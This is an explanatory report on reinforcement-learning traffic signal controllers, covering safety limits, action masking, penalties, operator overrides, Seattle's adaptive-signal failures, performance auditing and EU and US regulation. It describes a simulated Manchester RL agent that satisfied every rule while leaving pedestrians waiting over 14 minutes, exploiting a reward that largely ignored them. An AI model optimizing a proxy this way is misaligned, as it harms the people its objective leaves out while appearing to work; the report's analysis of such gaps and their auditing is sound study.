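Simulators often simplify these layers. The simulator that Satheesh and Powell used has no yellow light and briefly turns the affected signals red between stages. Adam and Schmidtner used three seconds of yellow and no all-red time. At a real junction with a longer intergreen, each change would take longer than it did in training.

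### What the limits still allow

| Limit | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted stages | Conflicting greens | Never running one of the stages |
| Minimum green | Greens too short to use safely | Greens of any greater length |
| Intergreen | Releasing traffic before the junction clears | Changing so often that much of the capacity is lost |
| Pedestrian clearance | Releasing traffic at people who are still crossing | Never showing a walk signal |
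| Maximum green | Holding one stage forever | Alternating between two stages and skipping a third |
| Fixed order with no skipping | Leaving out a stage | Long waits, if the maximum greens are long |
| Maximum wait | Any wait above the limit | Waits just below the limit |

The Manchester junction had the safety limits but no maximum green time, fixed order or maximum wait, so one agent could leave pedestrians waiting more than 14 minutes on average without breaking any rule.

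Pedestrian recall might not have helped either. Recall normally guarantees a walk signal in every cycle, but an agent that can choose any stage at any time doesn't follow a cycle. At the Seattle signals described in FHWA's report on the university district, recall makes the walk signal appear whenever the vehicle stage alongside it runs. If an RL agent never chose that stage, the walk signal would never appear. Recall would protect pedestrians only if the controller also had to run that stage within a fixed time.

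The controller has to plan ahead to enforce a maximum wait. Suppose pedestrians must get a walk signal within 90 seconds of pressing the button, the intergreen between stages lasts five seconds and the minimum green is seven. After 75 seconds, the agent requests a change from one vehicle stage to another. That change would take five seconds, the new stage at least seven and the change to the pedestrian stage five more, so the walk signal would appear after 92 seconds at the earliest. The controller must reject the request and start changing to the pedestrian stage by 85 seconds.

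Limits can also contradict one another. If a junction has three stages and each needs 27 seconds of pedestrian time and a five-second intergreen, the shortest cycle that serves them all is 96 seconds. A pedestrian who arrives just as a 7-second walk signal ends will wait 89 seconds for the next one. No controller, whether it learns or not, could meet a 60-second limit on pedestrian waits there, so engineers have to check the limits together before they set them.

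American agencies can write such limits into a contract. FHWA's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems*, published in 2012, offers sample requirements for adaptive control in general, including a minimum and maximum time for each stage and a ban on skipping any stage the agency names. Agencies choose which samples to use, so a city that doesn't ask for the ban on skipping may not get it.

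### Rejecting, masking and penalizing

Engineers can enforce a rule by having the controller reject forbidden requests, by removing forbidden actions before the agent chooses, or by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward.

Removing the actions in advance is called action masking. *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) proposes this mask for the minimum green:

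allowed actions = {current stage} if τ < g_min, otherwise all stages

Here τ is how long the current stage has been green and g_min is the minimum green time. The mask also blocks further changes during the yellow, so the agent can't switch to a different stage halfway through a change. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also uses masks to enforce these intervals and the rules about which movements may run together.

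Kwesiga and colleagues apply the mask inside the neural network, which gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose three stages score 2, 1 and 0, which gives them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the first stage is not allowed, the program replaces its score with a large negative number. Its probability falls to zero, and the others rise to 73 and 27 percent. The agent therefore spends no training time on requests that the controller would reject.

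The cabinet must still enforce its own limits, because the software that computes the mask can be wrong or out of date. If an engineer raises the minimum green in the cabinet from 7 to 10 seconds and nobody updates the mask, the agent may request a change between seconds 7 and 10 of the green, which the controller will reject.

A penalty lowers the reward for a forbidden action but leaves the action available. Adam and Schmidtner masked forbidden requests for one group of agents. Another agent could make such requests, with a penalty of 120 points each before weighting. An adjustable weight divides this agent's reward between bus delay and the delay of all vehicles, and the penalty belongs to the all-vehicle part. The penalty is therefore 60 points with half the weight on buses, 12 with 90 percent, and zero with all of it. This does little harm in their design because the controller rejects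 forbidden requests anyway. If the penalty were the only safeguard, an operator who put all the weight on buses would disable it.

The two approaches scored within about a percentage point of each other on a combined measure of bus and other delay at the three junctions where Adam and Schmidtner compared them. The agents also used different learning methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

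Satheesh and Powell adjust the penalty automatically. Their agents maximize

reward − λ × (violations − limit)

During training, the program raises λ (lambda) when estimated violations exceed the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when they don't. Once average violations are within the limit, the pressure to remove the remaining ones eases. The average covers all twelve movements at every junction in the network, so in a network of 16 junctions, one movement that never got a green would add only 1/192, or about half a percentage point, to the share of movements in violation.

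Penalties suit goals that have no sharp threshold. A 61-second wait is hardly worse than a 59-second one, so a penalty that grows with the wait, like the one in *DeCoR*, suits everyday waiting. Conflicting greens and crossing times need a rule that always holds, because a single violation can kill someone. A city can also combine the two, using a penalty to shorten ordinary waits and a firm maximum wait, enforced by the controller, in case the penalty fails.

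### How operators take over

Under FHWA's 2012 samples, a system should stop adapting when an operator orders it to, either for one group of signals or everywhere. It should also stop at scheduled times, when a chosen detector or communications link fails, or when too many detectors have failed. After a fault, the signals should return to a time-of-day plan or to isolated operation, in which each junction runs on its own.

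According to FHWA's accompanying guidance, operators typically override the system by choosing a stored plan or by changing the timings by hand as they watch the traffic. FHWA suggests scheduling non-adaptive control for predictable surges, such as the end of a factory shift, if the adaptive system would react too slowly.

An operator may also lock one stage, for example to clear traffic around a crash. This works quickly but holds all other traffic at a red light until the operator releases it, so forgetting to do so could be worse than the original problem. FHWA's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems* describes a manual command that overrides the schedule until an operator cancels it or a timer runs out. A similar timer would release a locked stage if the operator forgot.

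The newer samples also cover who may intervene. An agency can give different rights to managers, operators, maintenance staff and outside systems, and limit those rights by area, time of day and ownership of the equipment. Staff may work from a control center, at the roadside cabinet or over a secure remote connection. Only one person at a time may control a junction's settings, first come, first served, though an administrator can remove someone with fewer rights. This prevents two people from making contradictory changes, but it could delay an urgent change if a colleague has left the settings open and no administrator is on duty.

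How quickly an override takes effect depends on signal timing as well as staff. An operator's command has to wait for the same pedestrian crossing time and intergreen as an agent's request. Resynchronizing the junction with its neighbors can then take several minutes, as it does after a preemption.

Operators can also leave the agent in control and change its limits or weights. Adam and Schmidtner designed their agent so that an operator can change bus priority without retraining it. The table shows average delays in seconds at two simulated junctions. "Worst tenth" is the average delay for the 10 percent of other vehicles with the longest delays.

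| Control | Chicago, buses | Chicago, other vehicles | Chicago, worst tenth | New York, buses | New York, other vehicles | New York, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, bus weight 0.3 | 36 | 57 | 165 | 17 | 10 | 58 |
| RL, bus weight 0.5 | 31 | 58 | 174 | 14 | 11 | 60 |
| RL, bus weight 0.7 | 33 | 65 | 198 | 11 | 12 | 62 |
| Fixed timings (no learning) | 94 | 92 | 295 | 23 | 23 | 69 |

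In New York, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 saved each bus about five seconds and delayed other vehicles by about two. In Chicago, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 added 24 seconds for the worst-off drivers, with no measurable benefit to buses. The same change could therefore do harm at some junctions, so an operator would need results like these for each junction before adjusting the weight. Neither part of the reward includes pedestrians, so changing the weight can't give them priority.

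The field test in Chattanooga shows how closely engineers can supervise a new controller. Wang and colleagues ran their optimizer, which does not use RL, at four junctions for two hours around midday on four days in June 2021. It could change only the splits, and it sent new timings about every four minutes, after a program had checked that the signal controllers could accept them. The researchers and city engineers met online 15 minutes before each session. They watched live camera views of the junctions and of a highway ramp where a queue would have been dangerous. They also had a direct connection to each controller, equivalent to its front panel. A separate display showed the live sensor data that the optimizer used, so they could compare the data with conditions on the street. After each session, they restored the timings recorded beforehand.

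No city could give that much attention to hundreds of junctions all day. In ordinary service, most faults will first meet an automatic fallback.

### Seattle's communication and controller failures

In Seattle's university district, SDOT had planned to use its existing central adaptive software at 31 signals. According to FHWA's report, even minor, intermittent communication failures made the software unreliable. SDOT switched to the local software that it later tested on 15th Avenue NE, which cut the number of signals to six. The report does not describe either system as using RL.

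Intermittent faults can disrupt coordination for much longer than the faults themselves last. If a link fails for ten seconds six times an hour and the signals switch to their backup plan each time, they have to get back into step six times an hour, whereas a day-long failure triggers the plan only once. As in the earlier example of six preemptions an hour, the signals could be out of step for 27 minutes of every hour, because of one minute of lost communication. Waiting until the link has been stable for a while before resuming adaptive control would avoid most of this. The report doesn't say whether repeated switching caused the problems in Seattle, but local control reduces the risk because a junction that loses its link to the center can still adapt.

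The second failure, which was undiagnosed, was at NE 43rd Street, where the signals frequently went into flashing mode after SDOT connected the pedestrian counts. The controller there also had to work with adaptive control, emergency preemption and performance monitoring.

Flash mode kept the junction from showing dangerous signals, but it gave no walk signal to pedestrians, the people the project was meant to help. SDOT counted 1,582 pedestrians there in six hours on one day in July 2025, or about 264 an hour. An RL agent would be one more system connected to the same controller, so testing the agent alone would not show whether the controller could handle all the connected systems together.

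Some other faults were much more ordinary. One type of controller stored its data on SD memory cards, which are not designed for constant reading and writing. Several cards failed and SDOT had to replace them.

### Backup plans and the people who use them

A fallback plan becomes less effective if it isn't updated. The British government once estimated that signal plans lose about 3 percent of their effectiveness a year. At that rate, a plan that nobody has updated for eight years would have lost more than a fifth. This can go unnoticed under adaptive control, because the old plan causes no complaints while it isn't running.

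Suppose the fallback plan gives a single-lane approach 45 percent of the cycle. If 1,800 vehicles can pass per hour of green, the approach can serve 810 vehicles an hour. Traffic has since grown to 900 vehicles an hour, and the adaptive system has handled the increase by giving the approach more green. If that system fails for two hours, 180 cars will be left in a queue about 1.3 kilometers long, at seven meters per car. Failures may also come at a bad time. In Richardson, heavy rain disrupted the detectors and communications, and control went back to the city's usual system.

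Manual override also requires people who know how to time a signal. VivaCity promotes its RL controller partly as a way to avoid expensive manual recalibration, but engineers stay in practice and keep the stored plans current by doing that work. A city that stops recalibrating by hand saves money every year, but it may have nobody ready to take over when it needs to override the controller.

There is little direct evidence on whether engineers lose this skill. The closest comes from Seattle, where staff testing bicycle and pedestrian detection could often tell that a system had a problem but depended on the suppliers to find the cause. FHWA's report recommends systems with more detailed logs. The Seattle case does not show that the city's engineers had forgotten how to time signals.

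Seattle also came close to rehearsing its backup plan when it evaluated its adaptive software. During the week when SDOT turned the software off on 15th Avenue NE, average delay was 1.8 seconds per vehicle higher than in the following week. At a junction with 20,000 vehicles a day, that adds up to ten vehicle-hours of delay, a modest amount for a day's test of the backup plan. But the adaptive software had been running for less than two months, so the old timings had had little time to go out of date. Repeating the test every year would show whether the backup still works after longer use of adaptive control.

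## How cities audit signal systems

An operator can override a signal only after someone notices that it is working badly. Cities learn of problems from residents and staff, and increasingly from automated traffic signal performance measures (ATSPM), reports that software computes from the signal controllers' records. These reports work for any signal, whether its timings come from RL, another optimizer or fixed rules.

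### From event log to report

A modern controller records every change of its lights and every time a detector switches on or off, to a tenth of a second. Each entry holds the time, an event code and the number of the stage or detector. Code 82, for example, means a detector has switched on. According to the National Academies' *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026), controllers have held such data since the 1970s, but researchers began analyzing it only in the early 2000s. The standard list grew from 45 event codes in 2008 to 117 in 2019. Utah's transportation department developed open-source software that turns the entries into reports.

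Arrivals on green is the percentage of vehicles that reach the signal while it is green. It rises when coordination improves, but also when the green gets longer. If vehicles arrive at random and a controller raises the main road's green from 50 to 70 percent of the cycle, arrivals on green rise from 50 to 70 percent too, although coordination is no better and the side road has lost green time. Dividing arrivals on green by the green's share of the cycle gives the platoon ratio, which stays at 1 in this example.

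A split failure is a green that ends before the waiting queue has cleared. The software estimates it from the share of time that vehicles cover a detector at the stop line, measured once for the green and once for the first five seconds of red. Under a common rule, a failure is counted when both shares exceed 80 percent. If vehicles cover the detector for 27 seconds of a 30-second green and for 4.5 of the next five seconds, both shares are 90 percent, so some of the queue probably missed the green.

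Pedestrian delay is the time from the press of the button to the start of the walk signal. The National Academies describe it as an upper bound, because it measures the wait of the first person to arrive. If four people arrive 54, 30, 12 and 4 seconds before the walk signal, the reported delay is 54 seconds, while their average wait is 25 seconds. At crossings with pedestrian recall, people don't need to press the button, so the log may have no starting time.

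### Seattle's three alerts

SDOT tested a commercial ATSPM platform in Seattle's university district, on signals that included its adaptive pilot on 15th Avenue NE. SDOT's own final report, published by FHWA, describes three kinds of alert, all sent to engineers by email or phone.

A health alert uses a score out of 100 that combines several measures. Engineers weight each measure from 1 to 5, and the platform alerts them when the score differs from its average over the past 28 days by more than a set amount. A threshold alert is sent when a single measure crosses a limit, for example when arrivals on green fall below 50 percent or more than 15 percent of cycles have a split failure. A trend alert reports a large change for the worse from one month to the next.

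A weighted score can hide the same problems as a weighted reward. Suppose a health score gives arrivals on green and split failures a weight of 5 each and pedestrian delay a weight of 1. If the pedestrian part drops from 80 to 0, the total falls by only about 7 points (80 / 11), so an alert set for a 10-point drop would not go off.

Comparing a signal with its own recent past also misses slow declines and long-standing problems. If the score falls by one point a week, it is never more than about two points below its 28-day average, even after it has lost 50 points in a year. A crossing where people have always waited three minutes doesn't trigger the alert either, since nothing has changed. Fixed limits avoid both problems, but somebody has to choose them.

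### What the staff gained

SDOT did its own evaluation of the platform, largely by interviewing its staff. Both employees who were asked about the alerts said they now responded to problems they would not have known about before. Previously, engineers often learned of a badly timed signal from a complaint or a periodic review. The platform also saved them hours of daily site visits while they tuned the adaptive software. SDOT credits the alerts with much faster responses but gives no response times.

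SDOT also compared its use of the platform with a national list of 17 activities. It had achieved nine, including automated alerts for operational problems and checking residents' requests against the data. It had not achieved automated maintenance alerts, new agency policies or a shift toward setting priorities by performance. SDOT notes that the pilot covered less than 5 percent of the city's signals and "did not lead to a cultural or policy shift".

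Setting up the platform took more work than SDOT expected. Two makes of controller delivered their data differently, although both suppliers said they met the same standard, and the platform misread some of the data or received none. It also could not represent a stage that gives all pedestrians green at once until the supplier added one. The first Manchester experiment had also left out a pedestrian stage.

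Faulty detectors can also produce false reports that look plausible. A detector that is stuck on looks like a queue that never clears, so the software may report a split failure in every cycle. The National Academies suggest checking for greens that repeatedly run to their maximum when traffic is light, and Utah's software sends automatic alerts for such patterns. A Georgia dashboard reproduced in the National Academies' review shows that detectors in one region were working only 84.6 percent of the time.

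SDOT tested whether it could rely on vehicle location data without the controllers' logs. At seven junctions, it compared a week of reports based on both sources with a week based on vehicle data alone. The two weeks' hourly figures had correlations of 0.995 for traffic volume, 0.82 for arrivals on green and 0.80 for split failures. SDOT concludes that vehicle data can provide useful reports where a signal has no communications link. However, correlation only shows that two sets of figures rise and fall together, as they would with any regular rush hour. The correlation would still be perfect if the figures from vehicle data alone were 10 points too high in every hour.

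### Auditing with the controller's own measure

Accurate reports can still miss a proxy gap. In the Manchester simulation, an audit of vehicle delay would have ranked the RL agent that weighted vehicle and pedestrian delay equally well above actuated control, although pedestrians hardly ever got to cross.

Even the standard report on pedestrian delay might have missed the problem. It measures the time from a button press to the next walk signal, so if the software averages only completed waits, it leaves out requests that never get a walk signal. A crossing where this happened to every request would have no recorded delay. A city therefore also needs a count of requests that have gone unanswered for, say, two minutes.

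The Federal Highway Administration's guidance on evaluating adaptive control recommends generic measures that are not part of any system's own calculations, which keeps suppliers from evaluating their products with their own formulas. But its measures of smooth flow include travel time, delay, speed, stops and arrivals on green, so an evaluation of smooth flow could use independent measures and still cover only vehicles.

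| Source of the proxy gap | Would an independent measure of vehicle delay reveal it? | What else would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward omits pedestrians | No | Pedestrian waits and unanswered requests |
| The reward gives a group too little weight | Only if the group is in vehicles | Waits for each group and movement |
| Detectors miss vehicles | Yes | Counts from video |
| Detectors miss pedestrians | No | Counts from video |
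| People change their behavior | Partly | Crossing on red, and traffic across the whole area |

Location data from connected vehicles can provide an independent measure of signal performance. The Transportation Pooled Fund, a research program run by several states, used such data to estimate split failures, arrivals on green and travel times. More than 500 billion position records, accurate to about three meters, are available each month in the United States. The data can reveal a broken loop detector but don't include pedestrians.

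Most standard measures have the same bias. The National Academies' *Performance Measure Details* describes 26 signal measures, only four of them specifically about pedestrians. Related National Academies guidance suggests that an agency might emphasize smooth vehicle flow on a main road and pedestrian delay on a local street. On a main road that many people cross on foot, like Mercer Street, that approach would leave out the people most likely to wait too long. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Management Plans* has a better starting point for fairness: delay and the number of failed greens for every movement. For this to work, a city would have to count every pedestrian crossing as a movement.

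### Designing a better test

A useful audit starts with the measures the controller doesn't optimize. For a controller that minimizes vehicle delay, these include the average and longest pedestrian wait at each crossing, bus delay multiplied by the number of passengers, and split failures on minor movements. The city should publish the results separately for each group and district, because a combined average can hide a loss for 500 pedestrians behind a gain for 20,000 drivers.

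The next requirement is a long enough comparison. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference in average delay, a city needs roughly

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of days under each controller, σ is the standard deviation of daily average delay, and δ is the difference to detect. If delay typically varies by 1.5 seconds from one weekday to the next, detecting a difference of 1.8 seconds takes 11 days under each controller. Detecting half that difference takes 44 days under each. Seattle's on-off trial on 15th Avenue NE, which reported a difference of 1.8 seconds, ran for three days under each controller.

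Alternating the controllers in random order keeps weather and school holidays from biasing the comparison, but it can't show responses that take longer than a week, such as drivers moving house because the signals improved. To detect induced demand, the city would also have to track traffic across the area for a year or two and compare it with a similar area that kept its old signals.

Crashes matter more than delay but take far longer to study. To have the same 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in crashes, a city needs data from a period with about 350 crashes before the change and an equally long period after it. A corridor with 12 crashes a year would need 29 years of data before the change and 29 years after. A group of 300 junctions with two crashes a year each would need about seven months before and seven months after, so a city can learn about safety only by pooling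 data from many junctions.

Vehicle measures can't replace safety measures, because their relationship with safety is inconsistent. The National Academies cite Kabir and colleagues (2021), who found that a 1 percent increase in arrivals on green was associated with 1.12 percent fewer crashes at 121 junctions in Columbus, Ohio. But they also cite Kidando and colleagues (2021), who found that injuries were more severe at low-delay junctions in Tallahassee, Florida, possibly because drivers went through them faster. Both findings are associations, so a controller that raised arrivals on green might not prevent any crashes.

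Near misses happen more often than crashes, so studying them gives results sooner. The City of Bellevue's *Real-Time Traffic Signal Safety Interventions in Bellevue* (2026) describes a pilot at seven junctions near Seattle. Bellevue has used adaptive control at all its signals since 2016, and the project takes its signal records from SCATS, which does not use RL. The city says traditional signals optimize the flow of vehicles and don't respond to risks to pedestrians and cyclists. In the pilot, AI cameras detect events such as a person still in the crossing, and fixed logic in the controller gives the pedestrian more time or bans right turns on red.

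Bellevue's checks of the system are more rigorous than an ordinary delay report. Staff compare the supplier's record of each activation with the SCATS logs and with video, then label the activation by hand as correct or false. They check separately whether the cameras detected the right thing and whether the signal took the right action. If a camera correctly detects someone standing on the kerb and the controller extends the crossing time anyway, only the action is wrong.

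The first results are promising, but the evidence is weak. After two weeks, near misses involving pedestrians and other vulnerable road users had fallen by 42.9 percent with the right-turn ban and by 51.5 percent with the longer walk signal. Bellevue labels these figures preliminary and gives no counts. A drop from seven near misses to four would be a 42.9 percent reduction, and a change that small could easily happen by chance.

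### Complaints, contracts and public registers

Complaints can expose problems that nobody thought to measure, as they did on Mercer Street. Engineers with ATSPM can check a complaint against the log instead of waiting to see the problem themselves. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of harm, because people differ in how readily they complain, and someone who has stopped walking along a street may not report problems with its signals.

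An advisory board can ask for a measure that the transportation department doesn't produce. Seattle's pedestrian board in effect did this when it objected to counting a full bus as one car. Boards usually can't compel an answer, but Seattle's city council could, because it controlled whether more adaptive systems went ahead. A city auditor who doesn't report to the transportation department could recalculate published results. In Seattle's university project, a recalculation would have shown that the claim of a 129 percent improvement in arrivals on green was wrong.

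All of these people need data, so the purchase contract should include access to it. In 2022, Pittsburgh was preparing to buy a new adaptive system and new detectors. According to the presentation *City of Pittsburgh* (Thompson-Graves, 2022), the detection system had to provide open data that researchers could also use. The city planned to measure delay separately for buses, bicycles, pedestrians, cars and trucks, and to supplement those measurements with crash records and residents' reports to its 311 line. The presentation doesn't specify whether the new system would use RL.

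Auditors of an RL controller need more than an event log, which shows what the lights did but not what the agent measured or which stages it could have chosen. A contract could require the supplier to store the agent's inputs, its permitted actions, the action it requested and the version of its neural network for every decision. At one decision every five seconds, that is 17,280 short entries a day for each junction. An auditor could then replay a decision and test whether a larger pedestrian count would have changed it. The contract could also require the supplier to disclose the reward and its weights, and to announce any retraining.

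Residents can learn from public registers of algorithms that a system exists. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened such registers in 2020, and New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires city agencies to report each year on certain algorithmic tools. An entry should include what the system optimizes, whom it leaves out, and who measured the results, since "AI optimizes traffic flow" alone would be of little use to someone who waits too long to cross. A register limited to AI may also omit SCOOT, which uses no machine learning but caused the problems on Mercer Street.

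Privacy reviews can limit what cameras record about people, but a system that passes them could still make pedestrians wait too long. SDOT reports that all the technologies in its university project went through the city's privacy assessment and the review required by its Surveillance Ordinance.

### Why Seattle changed its systems

Seattle has changed or limited its adaptive signals several times, for different reasons. On Mercer Street, the city lengthened walk signals amid complaints, and the council later restricted further adaptive systems. In the university district, communication failures led SDOT to give up its central adaptive software. None of the published accounts describes a routine report on vehicle delay revealing the problem.

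The third change followed the failed attempt to adjust signals to crowds at NE 43rd Street. The ATSPM platform worked much better than this pedestrian system, but SDOT says it was lessons from the failed pilot that informed an update to its pedestrian policy. The policy now favors automatic walk signals citywide, not just in the busiest districts. The city replaced a complicated detection system with a simple rule that anyone can check by standing at the crossing.

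SDOT has not abandoned adaptive control and says it will evaluate more locations. There is less evidence from other cities. Greater Manchester chose another supplier for its wider network after the VivaCity trials of RL, but the announcement doesn't give dissatisfaction with RL as a reason.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) give the example of a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly. The guidelines exclude a platform that analyzes traffic but doesn't directly change the signals. An RL controller that chooses stages resembles the first example, while a tool that sends recommendations to engineers, like Google's Green Light, resembles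 the second.

Under the draft, a system is high-risk only if the road authority or operator that uses it is a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate law on essential services. Two cities could therefore run the same controller but have different duties. An authority doesn't have to tell its supplier that it is a critical entity.

In July, the EU changed the definition that the draft had interpreted. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software used solely to optimize performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

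A supplier could argue that its RL controller only optimizes traffic, since a separate conflict monitor prevents conflicting greens. This argument has some support in the draft guidelines, under which authorities should consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. But the European Commission warns that a malfunction in a similar kind of traffic control system could cause gridlock, obstruct ambulances and make crashes more likely. A proxy gap fits the definition poorly, because a controller that makes pedestrians wait so long that they cross on red may endanger them while working as its designers trained it to, without any failure or malfunction.

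The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They postponed the duties for this category of high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, and the law firm Garrigues. From then on, providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Organizations that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, though the law sets no required level.

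The AI Act's high-risk rules will do little to show who waits longest. For many kinds of high-risk AI, public bodies must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, but the Act exempts critical infrastructure, including road traffic. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so SCOOT and SCATS may fall outside the Act altogether, even where they create the same problems as a learned controller.

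### American rules

American law regulates traffic signals more directly than it regulates the software that times them. The national manual on traffic control devices forbids a controller to vary the length of the yellow from cycle to cycle within one timing plan, so an RL agent may not shorten it to save time. The manual also recommends minimum walk and crossing times. It doesn't set a maximum wait for pedestrians, so a controller can meet these standards and still rarely give pedestrians a walk signal.

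Federal highway regulations also require a systems engineering analysis for traffic technology projects that use the Highway Trust Fund. The analysis covers the project's requirements, the alternatives, testing and the resources needed to run the project. A city could use this analysis to set a maximum pedestrian wait before it buys anything, but the regulations do not require it to.

Disability law lets some pedestrians challenge signals in court. In 2020, a federal court found that New York City had violated the Americans with Disabilities Act because very few of its pedestrian signals were accessible to blind people. That case concerned how signals communicate, not how long people wait. State law may add little on timing. California's environmental rules, for example, generally exempt signal retiming from analysis of the traffic it might attract.
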